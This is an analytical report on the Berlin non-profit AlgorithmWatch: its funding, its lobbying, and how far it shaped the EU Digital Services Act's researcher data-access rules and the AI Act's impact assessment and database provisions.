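# AlgorithmWatch's influence and track record in European digital policy

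## AlgorithmWatch, EU lawmaking and how influence is judged

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It investigates the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people, known as automated decision-making, and campaigns for laws to govern it. Its subjects range from how social networks rank posts to how police use facial recognition. Much of its political work has concerned two EU laws, the Digital Services Act of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024. It is hard to establish how much credit it deserves for either, because companies, governments and many other campaign groups were also trying to influence the texts.

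The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms and search engines handle illegal content and other harms. The strictest rules apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to elections or fundamental rights. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data from these platforms.

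The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, but most of its duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or policing. It has separate rules for providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some duties and banned systems that produce fake nude images of real people.

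### Origins and working method

AlgorithmWatch lists four founders: technology ethics researcher Lorena Jaume-Palasí, data journalist and software entrepreneur Lorenz Matzat, computer scientist Katharina Anna Zweig, and journalist Matthias Spielkamp, who is still its executive director. In *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability*, the media scholar Bruns (2025) summarised a keynote in which Spielkamp looked back on the organisation's first ten years. The idea came from a report by Nick Diakopoulos that called for investigative reporting on the power of algorithms. Such work needed a journalist's speed, but newsrooms increasingly lacked the means to do it, which left room for a philanthropically funded group that would use the tools of data journalism. The founders worked unpaid at first and went public at the re:publica conference in 2016 with a manifesto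 on automated decision-making. The present company dates from 2017, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting*.

One of AlgorithmWatch's early research projects led to a political demand. During the 2017 German federal election, some 1,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that ran searches on set topics every few hours and sent the results to AlgorithmWatch, a method researchers call data donation. Several German state media authorities supported the project, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* was its media partner. The roughly 8 million sets of results differed very little from one volunteer to the next, an undramatic finding for a campaigning organisation to publish. Bruns noted that the finding was limited because the search terms were generic and the volunteers did not represent the electorate. Researchers would depend less on volunteers if the law obliged platforms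 to open their data. AlgorithmWatch was among the early groups to call for such a law, and it continued its data-donation work on Instagram and elsewhere.

AlgorithmWatch calls this combination "evidence-based advocacy" in *Our Approach*. It starts with studies, investigative journalism and policy analysis, then makes recommendations and spreads them through policy work and campaigns. Separate teams do this work. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, two journalists reported on automation in Europe and ran a fellowship that paid eight outside reporters €7,200 each. A technical research team, set up in summer 2024, tested chatbots and platforms. The policy staff wrote statements on draft laws and testified before the Bundestag, the German parliament. Because researchers and campaigners work in the same organisation, a finding can reach a lawmaker quickly, but the people who judge whether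 the research had an effect are often the people who use it to raise money. The same annual report combines its account of successes with appeals for new supporting members.

### Money and staff

AlgorithmWatch is a small organisation that employed an average of 27 people in 2025, up from 21.5 in 2024. Its *Financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026) reports income of €2,010,861 for the year, of which €1,928,193 came from grants and only €35,379 from donations. Income fell slightly while staff costs rose by about 30%, turning a surplus of €341,000 in 2024 into a loss of €10,000 in 2025. The auditors, Martina Schmidt-Wirtschaftsprüfung, gave the accounts a clean opinion. Their *Bericht über die freiwillige Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31.12.2025* (2026) notes that most of the funding is for particular projects, although AlgorithmWatch also raised substantial sums in 2025 to build and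 maintain the organisation itself. This matters for a campaign group because an EU law can take three years or more from proposal to adoption, and a project grant may run out before then.

Four funders each supplied more than a tenth of the 2025 budget. The German Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), AlgorithmWatch's entry in the official register of those who lobby the Bundestag and federal government, gives the amounts in bands:

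| Funder | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Federal Ministry for Education, Family Affairs, Senior Citizens, Women and Youth | €420,001–430,000 |
| Alfred Landecker Foundation | €270,001–280,000 |
| Schöpflin Stiftung | €270,001–280,000 |
| Stiftung Mercator | €230,001–240,000 |

These four funders, none of them a technology company, together provided about 60% of AlgorithmWatch's income. The largest is a ministry of a government that AlgorithmWatch lobbies. That dependence is worth bearing in mind, although the money was for AlgorithmWatch's part in a consortium project under a federal democracy programme. In the same entry, AlgorithmWatch declared that it spent between €30,001 and €40,000 on lobbying in 2025 and used the equivalent of 0.51 full-time posts for it. Those figures cover Berlin and exclude any work in Brussels.

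The technology industry, on the other side, has far more money. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profits that monitor corporate lobbying, published the latest count of the sector's lobbying spending in Brussels, which was €151 million a year. The total covers 733 digital-industry groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025) and is based on the EU transparency register, a public database where organisations that try to influence EU policy declare their lobbying budgets. Meta alone declared €10 million (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*), which is about five times AlgorithmWatch's entire income.

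These figures are approximate. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), training material for journalists, warns that organisations report their own data, sanctions are weak, some lobbying never reaches the register and some entries are implausible. LobbyControl's newer *Lobby League 2026* (2026) adds up only the 173 companies and associations, across all industries, that declare €1 million or more, for a total of €381.75 million. The technology sector accounted for €73 million of this, according to the Green member of the European Parliament Daniel Freund in *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026). That figure is lower because of the cut-off, so it does not show that spending halved.

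Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) puts the digital industry's EU lobbying spending at €97 million in 2021, when lawmakers were working on the DSA, and €113 million in 2023, the main year of negotiation on the AI Act. The 2023 figure is about 63 times AlgorithmWatch's total income that year, which was €1.8 million. This ratio compares resources and does not measure influence, because the industry's money covered every digital file in Brussels and the companies did not all want the same thing.

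### How an EU law is made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law, usually after holding a public consultation and assessing the law's likely effects. This is the easiest stage for an outside group to intervene, because once an idea is in the proposal, opponents need a majority to remove it.

Two institutions then work on the proposal in parallel. In the European Parliament, one or more committees take charge. A member called the rapporteur drafts a position, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Members propose amendments, sometimes thousands, and both campaigners and companies supply ready-made wording. The committee votes, and then the full Parliament (the plenary) approves or changes the result. Much of this leaves a public record of drafts, amendments and votes.

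The Council, which represents the national governments, is harder to follow. Officials go through the text in working groups before ambassadors and ministers agree on a common position. According to PULSE-Z, lobbyists approach the member states' permanent representations in Brussels and focus on countries whose position could decide the outcome. They also lobby ministries at home before a government has settled its position. For AlgorithmWatch, this national route starts in Berlin, because Germany has the largest population of any member state and therefore the most weight in Council votes.

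Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission then meet in a trilogue, a series of closed talks to agree on the final text. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's version and one for the compromise. Outside groups cannot attend, so they depend on leaked drafts, contacts among the negotiators and public letters timed to the meetings. Parliament and Council must still vote on the outcome but seldom reopen it.

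Lobbying continues after a law is adopted. The Commission issues guidelines and detailed rules, governments name the authorities that will enforce the law, and the EU can amend it, as it did with the AI Act in 2026. In October 2025, for example, AlgorithmWatch sent Germany's digital ministry an 11-page statement on the draft law for applying the AI Act, according to the Lobbyregister.

### Four tests of influence

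Showing that an organisation changed a law requires evidence that it caused the change, beyond the fact that the law includes what it demanded. Four tests help to separate stronger claims of influence from weaker ones.

First, the organisation must have made its demand in a dated document before the change took place. If the Commission had already announced the same measure, a later position paper supports it but could not have prompted it.

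The next sign of influence is that successive versions of the text move closer to the group's demand. Readers can check this by comparing the proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the final law. Political scientists use the term "preference attainment" when they compare outcomes with what a group wanted. However, a group that asks for what the majority already favours will score well on this measure without having done anything.

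Judging whether AlgorithmWatch influenced a law requires weighing other explanations. The rapporteur may have held the same view for years, a scandal may have changed the mood, or a large government may have wanted the clause for its own reasons. The case for influence is stronger when the demand was unusual, when the law adopts the organisation's distinctive wording, or when a lawmaker or official document credits the organisation and there was no incentive to flatter it.

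The last test of influence is whether a change survives. An amendment that Parliament adopts but the trilogue removes shows only that the group persuaded some members. Even a right that reaches the final law may prove unusable, or a later amendment may postpone it.

Rival explanations are by far the hardest of these to settle, partly because trilogues are closed. Negotiators trade clauses across a whole law, so a provision may survive because one side gave way on an unrelated article, and the final text doesn't record why. According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, commissioners, their cabinets and senior staff publish information on their meetings with lobbyists. These records can show that a group had access, but a meeting is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

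Joint campaigns also make AlgorithmWatch's influence hard to isolate. It belongs to F5, an alliance with Reporters Without Borders Germany, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, the Society for Civil Rights and Wikimedia Germany. It has opposed biometric surveillance with the German Reclaim Your Face coalition, and it pressed for changes to the AI Act largely alongside other groups. When many organisations sign one letter, a lawmaker who acts on it is responding to all of them. Only the participants know who drafted the key sentence or whose research made it persuasive, and each has an interest in how credit is assigned.

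### Three views of what it achieved

Spielkamp credits AlgorithmWatch's advocacy with helping to shape the DSA. The organisation studied how to open up platforms' data and published a policy brief calling for "meaningful transparency" to be at the centre of the new law. According to Bruns's summary of the keynote, EU leaders then adopted many of its proposals, and an open letter with more than 6,000 supporters also affected the law's development. The argument is stronger for giving a definite sequence of events, which dated documents can confirm or refute. But both men have ties to AlgorithmWatch. Spielkamp is its founder, and Bruns belongs to a research centre that has it as a partner.

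Others credit the gains to a movement. The *Annual report 2025* of the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 17 funding partners, refers to its community's "collective power"; in that year the fund supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries. On this view AlgorithmWatch was one contributor among many, valuable for its evidence or its contacts in Berlin, and it matters little who won a particular clause. AlgorithmWatch itself sometimes claims only a share of the credit. In its 2024 annual report, Spielkamp wrote of the growing pressure on technology companies that "we've contributed significantly to it". The view fits how the campaigns worked, but it can leave each member's contribution untested because everyone in the coalition is assumed to have contributed.

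The third view is that stronger interests limit what such groups can win. LobbyControl argued in its *EU Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) that money decides who can follow a law through all its stages, commission studies and keep an office near the institutions. Figures on access are consistent with this view. Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* count of meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 European election. Google has had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. Across all policy fields, NGOs had 16% of meetings with commissioners' cabinets in 2025, down from 22% during the previous Commission, according to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026).

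The argument covers governments as well as companies. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, described a corporate campaign against EU data protection that Germany and Ireland supported. AlgorithmWatch partly agrees with this diagnosis. Its *From evidence to impact*, which announced a three-year grant, conceded that digital-rights groups "aren't nearly as influential as they should be" and contrasted them with the much richer environmental movement. Most people who hold this view campaign against corporate lobbying, and they have to explain why groups with so little money won anything. Meeting counts and budgets also measure effort, which is easier to count than effect.

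## The Digital Services Act: access to platform data

AlgorithmWatch's strongest claim to have influenced EU law concerns Article 40 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Its campaign for this access drew on a study of Instagram that it abandoned in 2021 after Facebook objected.

### The Instagram project

On 3 March 2020 AlgorithmWatch invited volunteers to install a browser add-on that copied their Instagram feeds to a database. About 1,500 people eventually took part. Working with newsrooms such as *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Germany and Mediapart in France, the researchers studied which pictures and videos Instagram showed users. They concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and made semi-nude photos more visible. They also found that politicians probably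 reached more people when their posts contained no text. AlgorithmWatch (2021) acknowledged that it could not audit the algorithm precisely.

Facebook, Instagram's owner, denied both findings. In May 2020 it told AlgorithmWatch that the research was "flawed in a number of ways", and in March 2021 it again criticised the method. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company never listed the flaws and refused to support its criticism with its own data. Outsiders therefore could not settle the dispute.

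In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting and raised new objections. Its terms of service prohibited automated data collection, and it argued that the add-on broke EU privacy law by capturing posts from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were sharing only what Facebook had shown them, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, which anyone could check in the published code. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat and decided it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

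AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised copies. It made the story public in August, after Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a similar tool. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* quotes a statement in which Facebook said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the research could continue within Facebook's terms, and added, "We did not threaten to sue them." The two sides differ mainly over the meaning of "formal engagement", a phrase that does not explicitly refer to a court.

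### What AlgorithmWatch asked for before the proposal

AlgorithmWatch was already campaigning for data access before the project closed. In September 2020, three months before the Commission proposed the DSA, it responded to the public consultation, using the Instagram findings as its opening example. *Our response to the European Commission’s planned Digital Services Act* (2020) called for binding rules on who could obtain platform data, and for an EU institution to enforce them and rule on companies' confidentiality claims. It also asked for archives of all advertisements and a process to work out how to audit algorithms.

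A month later, 17 academics and 24 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, signed AlgorithmWatch's *Putting Meaningful Transparency at the Heart of the Digital Services Act*, which repeated the demands on data access. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, spoke at a webinar where AlgorithmWatch presented its recommendations, according to the European Policy Centre's *The EU Digital Services Act*.

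The December 2020 proposal included access for vetted researchers, in what was then Article 31. AlgorithmWatch had made its demand before then, but so had others. In October 2020, Parliament had adopted three resolutions on the DSA, all calling for more transparency, as AlgorithmWatch's *Zivilgesellschaftliche Koalition fordert verbindliche Transparenzregeln für Online-Plattformen* noted at the time. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which signed the coalition statement, had sent the Commission its own submission, *Responses to the European Commission’s consultation on the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Blankertz and Jaursch, 2020).

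The details of the proposal also weaken the case for direct influence. AlgorithmWatch wanted a central EU institution, but the Commission gave most of the work to national regulators. It also wanted disclosure to follow a platform's technical functions, such as ranking or advertising, because it considered categories of harm too political. The Commission instead tied access to research on systemic risks and restricted it to academics. The proposal shared AlgorithmWatch's general aim, which many others supported, but left out the more distinctive parts of the group's design. This suggests AlgorithmWatch added evidence and backing to an idea that was already gaining support.

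### Two open letters and Parliament's votes

The closure of the Instagram project gave AlgorithmWatch a concrete case to put to lawmakers. On 1 September 2021 it sent the European Parliament and the national governments an open letter asking them to use the DSA to stop platforms from suppressing research. According to Open Future's *Open research in the public interest* (2021), 35 organisations and 6,126 individuals signed the letter. In October the MEP Patrick Breyer cited the case in a written question to the Commission.

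AlgorithmWatch and the campaign group Global Witness sent a second letter on 26 November to the members of Parliament's internal market committee, which was in charge of the DSA. On behalf of 29 organisations and 22 researchers, they asked that Article 31 give civil society organisations access to data alongside universities, and that platforms lose the right to resist requests by citing trade secrets (AlgorithmWatch, 2021). They warned lawmakers not to trade one demand for the other. By AlgorithmWatch's count, 50 civil society organisations, 38 researchers and more than 6,000 petitioners supported the two letters.

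The committee adopted both changes in December. AlgorithmWatch's *DSA milestone* presented the vote as proof that its work had "made an impact". The full Parliament approved the text on 20 January 2022, and nobody tried to reopen Article 31. But the Council wanted to keep the trade-secrets ground and make access harder, according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU Parliament approves its negotiating position on the DSA*. In its reply to Breyer, the Commission insisted that vetted researchers needed an academic affiliation. Parliament therefore entered the trilogue without support from the Council or the Commission for either change.

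### The March 2022 demands and the final law

*Priorities for the Digital Services Act Trilogues* (2022) set out AlgorithmWatch's demands for the last phase of the talks. Negotiators reached a deal on 23 April 2022. The table compares the main demands with the final law, in which Article 31 became Article 40.

| Demand in March 2022 | Final DSA | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data access for civil society researchers | Article 40(12) opens public data to researchers at non-profit bodies. Non-public data requires affiliation to a research organisation, which can include civil society groups that do scientific research. | Won for public data, partly won for non-public data |
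| No trade-secrets ground for contesting requests | Article 40(5) keeps the ground. | Lost |
| Legal protection for data donation | The law contains no explicit protection. | Lost |
| An independent intermediary to vet researchers and handle access | National regulators vet researchers. Article 40(13) allows advisory mechanisms "where necessary". | Lost |
| Auditors independent of platforms and vetted by the Commission | Article 37 bars conflicts of interest, including related non-audit work in the year before or after an audit. The Commission does not vet auditors. | Partly won |
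| Advertising archives that show buyers, excluded groups and removed advertisements | Article 39 requires the names of buyers and the main criteria for excluding groups. For removed advertisements, platforms withhold the content and the buyer. | Partly won |
| EU-level enforcement by an independent unit in the Commission | Article 56 puts the Commission in charge of the special duties of very large platforms, without an independent unit. | Won, except for the independent unit |

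In most of these demands, AlgorithmWatch endorsed amendments that Parliament had already adopted. It was defending Parliament's text against the other institutions' versions, so a win in the table does not show that AlgorithmWatch originated the clause.

Enforcement is the clearest example. Under the Commission's proposal, a platform's main supervisor would have been the regulator in the country where the company had its EU base, usually Ireland or Luxembourg. AlgorithmWatch had asked for an EU enforcement body in 2020, but its own March 2022 paper credited the Council with moving the powers to the Commission. After the deal, however, AlgorithmWatch's *The Digital Services Act* listed strong EU enforcement among the gains achieved "thanks in part to the collective efforts of civil society". Governments had their own reasons to centralise, such as the slow enforcement of EU privacy law, and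 the votes to do it. The result matches what AlgorithmWatch wanted but is weak evidence of its influence.

National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, still vet researchers. Under Article 40(9) (Council of the European Union, 2022), researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the platform's country of establishment makes the final decision. A German researcher who wants non-public data from a platform based in Dublin therefore depends on the Irish regulator.

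The rules on auditors also appear weaker in practice than AlgorithmWatch hoped. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) commented in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors had so far largely checked only procedures. X, formerly Twitter, received the only critical report of the first round and then changed its auditor.

### How far the trade-secrets demand succeeded

The four tests of influence give a mixed result for the trade-secrets demand. The November letter came before the committee vote, which supports the case for AlgorithmWatch's influence, but only by less than three weeks, and members had already been negotiating their text for months. The letter probably strengthened a position that some of them already held.

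The Commission's proposal allowed a platform to ask for changes to a data request that threatened its trade secrets. Parliament moved towards the demand by deleting that ground, but the Council kept it, and the final law retained it in almost the same words as the proposal.

Several other factors could explain Parliament's vote. Global Witness co-wrote the letter, dozens of others signed it, and Facebook's action against the New York researchers had made the issue topical. AlgorithmWatch credited the campaign, but its announcement quoted no lawmaker who did the same. Breyer's question shows that at least one member of Parliament knew about the Instagram case, but not why the committee deleted the clause.

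Negotiators dropped the deletion in the trilogue, so the demand fails the last test. AlgorithmWatch blamed "a massive lobbying campaign from Big Tech" for weaknesses in the DSA as a whole. The documents show only that governments in the Council wanted to keep this clause, not whether companies had persuaded them.

The surviving clause still requires a platform that cites trade secrets to propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator, not the platform, makes the decision. This is closer to AlgorithmWatch's September 2020 request for a public arbiter of confidentiality claims than to its later demand to remove the clause. The Commission's original proposal already included this procedure.

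### The delegated act of July 2025

Vetted researchers could not use their new right until the Commission had written detailed rules, known as a delegated act. AlgorithmWatch made submissions at two stages. AlgorithmWatch's *Call for Evidence* covered six areas:

- access for a broad range of researchers
- access to documents on how platforms govern their services
- scrutiny of platforms' requests for exemptions
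- reliable access to public data
- protection of independent research from abuse by platforms
- independent bodies to advise on applications

In its later response to the draft, AlgorithmWatch also proposed ways to make companies report data accurately and passed on other researchers' suggestions about which kinds of data the act should mention.

The final act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), met some of these requests. Its recitals list many kinds of data that researchers can seek, including the results of tests on new features, records of content moderation and logs of changes to algorithms. Platforms must give reasons when they ask to amend a data access request. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal, although they can justify tighter security. This makes the trade-secrets clause less of an obstacle than AlgorithmWatch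 had feared in 2022.

The act offers much less on independent advice. Regulators can consult outside experts, and a platform that contests a request can propose mediation, which regulators may decline. The act concerns vetted access to internal data and largely leaves out public data and protection from platforms' terms of service. The recitals resemble AlgorithmWatch's requests in several places, but many researchers and organisations took part in the same consultations, and the act does not show whose submission prompted which sentence.

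In *New Data Access rules are here*, Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, called the drafting "quite promising" but said the rules would have to be used before anyone could tell whether they worked. Others saw a more basic problem in that applicants must specify the data they want before they know what a platform holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* called this "the data standoff". Platforms must now publish catalogues of their data, which should help, but the catalogues need not be complete.

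The right took effect in October 2025, 20 months late. AlgorithmWatch had tried to use it on the original date in February 2024, with a request about chatbots and the European elections. In the first week of the new rules, it sent the German regulator a request for internal Google data on AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. As AlgorithmWatch explained in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it wanted to know how many people still clicked through to websites after a search.

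Progress since then has been slow. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers across the EU and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In March, Goanta and Iamnitchi's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) described the rejection of their application and advised others on how to prepare.

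### X and the search for nudification tools

Access to public data has a longer record because Article 40(12) has applied since 2023. The provision covers material that anyone can see on a platform but that researchers need to collect automatically to study at scale.

AlgorithmWatch relied on this right in June 2025, when it asked several companies for data to help it find nudification tools, the apps and websites that make fake sexualised images of real people. It was collecting reports from the public and building a system to detect posts and accounts that promoted the tools, so it could report them and document how they spread.

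The companies responded differently. Apple and Google made their app store data fairly easy to obtain, and early tests suggested that the most blatant tools were hard to find there. Meta attached burdensome conditions, some of which made it difficult to report harmful content. X refused outright, saying AlgorithmWatch had failed to connect its project to a systemic risk in the EU, although the DSA lists gender-based violence among those risks. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that many other applicants had received the same wording, and that X did not answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint of 23 July or its later emails.

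AlgorithmWatch nevertheless found X accounts, some with hundreds of followers, that openly advertised such tools. When it reported one post, X replied that the post did not break its rules. The project documented a failure at X, but AlgorithmWatch reported no resulting change in the company's conduct.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. The reasoning became public the next month, when Republicans on a US congressional committee released the decision. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) described a system that hardly functioned. For five months after the duty to give researchers data access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and it told the Commission that three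 part-time employees handled the work.

The Commission also settled several disputed points about Article 40(12). Platforms cannot charge researchers for access without offering a free alternative. They cannot reject researchers for working outside the EU or lacking an institutional affiliation. Research on how people use a platform counts as research on systemic risk, even if it includes data from outside the EU. Platforms also cannot use their terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data (collecting it with automated tools).

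The ruling on scraping provided much of the protection that AlgorithmWatch had failed to win in 2022. It would cover only part of what the Instagram project did, because volunteers' personal feeds can include posts that are not public. AlgorithmWatch had continued to campaign for this protection after the law passed. In its *Open letter*, it joined Mozilla, Amnesty International and others in urging that platforms "must not hinder independent public interest research".

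The Commission issued its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, almost a year before AlgorithmWatch requested the data on nudification tools, so AlgorithmWatch's dispute with X did not start the case. The Commission drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts, which fits the view that such gains come from a wider movement.

### The position in late 2026

X's first proposals to comply were inadequate (Samuel, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted a revised plan. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with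 Digital Services Act* (2026), so the Commission added clarifications about how X must carry it out.

Even full compliance may leave researchers with poor data. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's minimum follower requirement alone excluded 49% of the posts users had seen. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields the company sends to an ordinary browser. Many of the missing fields concerned moderation and ranking, which AlgorithmWatch had set out to study on Instagram in 2020.

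X is also challenging the fine itself in the EU courts, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A ruling for X could undo the Commission's interpretation of Article 40(12), including the protection for scraping. In the latest items on its DSA page as of late November 2026, AlgorithmWatch reported no data from X for the nudification project and no decision on the Google request, which was then 13 months old.

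## The AI Act: demands won, lost and later weakened

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed most duties on the providers of AI systems. AlgorithmWatch argued that the danger also depends on who uses a system and for what, which nobody can fully foresee when the system goes on sale. One of its examples was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. The authorities then demanded money back without evidence of any crime. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care.

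### The 2022 demands and the 2024 law

AlgorithmWatch published its demands in 2022, on the day Parliament's two lead committees were due to release their draft report. Many of them had already appeared in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, a joint statement from 115 organisations that it had drafted with nine other groups. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (April 2024), to which two AlgorithmWatch staff members contributed, the coalition compared the Act's final text with its demands.

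| AlgorithmWatch's demand | Commission's 2021 proposal | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessments for all high-risk systems, and for any AI system a public authority uses | No such duty for deployers | Public bodies and some private deployers must assess high-risk systems. | Partly won |
| A public register of all high-risk uses, and of every use by a public authority | Only providers register | Public authorities register high-risk uses, but entries on policing and migration are not public. | Partly won |
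| A broad definition of AI | Broader than the Council's later draft | The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. | Partly won |
| No exemption for national security | Exemption for military systems | The Act exempts both military and national-security systems. | Lost |
| Disclosure of the environmental impact of all AI systems | No mandatory disclosure | Providers of large general-purpose models must document energy use. | Won in small part |
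| More prohibitions, with fewer loopholes | A few prohibitions with exceptions | The Act has more prohibitions, but many have exceptions for police or migration authorities. | Partly won |

AlgorithmWatch wanted a broad definition of AI because a simple program can do as much damage as a complex one. The final definition covers a system only if it "infers" how to produce its results. A scoring formula that officials wrote by hand may therefore fall outside the Act, even if its effects are serious.

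AlgorithmWatch's clearest defeat was on national security. The Council was already discussing an exemption for it in 2022, and AlgorithmWatch asked lawmakers to bring the field explicitly under the Act. The final law exempts any system that a public authority or private company develops or uses solely for national security. According to the coalition, a government could invoke the exemption to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. The obstacle was governments protecting their own powers, which fits the view that groups like AlgorithmWatch win only what states will tolerate.

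The Act's prohibitions are also partial. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but lets police and migration authorities use it. It restricts live facial recognition in public spaces but permits some police uses, and it does not ban facial recognition on recorded footage.

### How the impact assessment works

A deployer carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. Article 27 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the deployer to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. The deployer must also identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harm they could suffer. It must explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act,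 and update them if circumstances change.

The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) points out that this leaves out ordinary private employers. For example, a public university that screens job applicants with a high-risk system must assess it, but a supermarket chain using the same system does not have to. Providers have a separate duty to consider risks to fundamental rights, but they may know little about a particular workplace. The paper also notes that the Act sets no explicit penalty for a deployer that skips the assessment.

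Late in the negotiations, lawmakers dropped a requirement to consult outsiders, such as civil society groups and the people affected. The coalition's more fundamental objection was that the Act requires deployers to list risks but does not explicitly require them to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, read the duty more strictly and argued that deployers must use the results to prevent or reduce risk. The wording of Article 27 partly supports the coalition, since it mentions only measures to take once a risk has materialised.

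### What the public database shows

The EU database is meant to show outsiders which high-risk systems exist and where public authorities use them. Providers enter each system's purpose, the information it uses and its basic logic. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, a public authority must then register itself, select the system and record its own use. The authority's entry includes a summary of the impact assessment, so the two demands AlgorithmWatch partly won depend on each other.

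Private deployers do not have to register, so most commercial uses stay out of public view. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control contain less information and go into a secure section that only certain authorities can see. Journalists and campaigners therefore cannot use the database to check the areas where the coalition considered the risks to rights most severe.

### Rival claims to the impact assessment

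In its April 2024 round-up, the coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced EU institutions of the need for" the assessments. The sequence of events supports this claim. The Commission's proposal did not require the assessments, the coalition asked for the requirement while Parliament was still preparing its position, and the final law includes it.

Others campaigned for the same provision. In September 2023, the Brussels Privacy Hub and more than 130 academics called for an assessment that would cover the private sector and involve the people affected (Werner (2023), in *Brussels Privacy Hub and Over 100 Academics Sign Appeal*). Two months later, two European networks representing more than 60 equality bodies and human rights institutions made similar requests in Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement*. Their members are public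 authorities that handle discrimination complaints, so they could explain from experience why they needed this evidence.

Both appeals came after Parliament had added the assessment to its text, so they cannot have led to its inclusion, but they may have helped keep it there during the trilogue. Lawmakers still rejected many of the demands in them, including full coverage of private companies and mandatory consultation.

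Mantelero credits the European Parliament with securing the assessment, which the Commission's proposal had neglected. He traces the idea to human rights impact assessments, which companies already used in other fields. Lasek-Markey and Hogan date that method to the 1990s and note that in 2018 Mantelero proposed adapting it to AI. The coalition probably helped persuade Parliament to adopt the assessment, but did not invent it.

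AlgorithmWatch's own contribution is harder to establish. It helped draft the joint statement and wrote part of the 2024 round-up, but the round-up credits Sarah Chander of the Equinox Racial Justice Institute with leading the group for three years. This is good evidence that AlgorithmWatch took part in a successful campaign, but weak evidence that the result depended on its involvement.

### Which demands were AlgorithmWatch's own

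Environmental disclosure is the best candidate for a distinctive contribution by AlgorithmWatch. The organisation based this demand on early findings from SustAIn, its research project on the sustainability of AI. It wanted figures disclosed for every system, regardless of risk, covering development, training and the underlying infrastructure.

The Act adopted a much narrower version. Providers of general-purpose models that need large amounts of data and electricity must document their energy consumption, and the Commission must develop a way to measure it. The Act also calls for technical standards to help high-risk systems use fewer resources. It does not cover water or minerals, which the coalition wanted later rules to address.

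AlgorithmWatch had its own research on this subject, so it is plausible that it had an influence separate from the wider coalition's. But the 115 organisations had also asked for public information on resource use and greenhouse gas emissions, and the 2024 round-up credits civil society and researchers in general with raising the issue.

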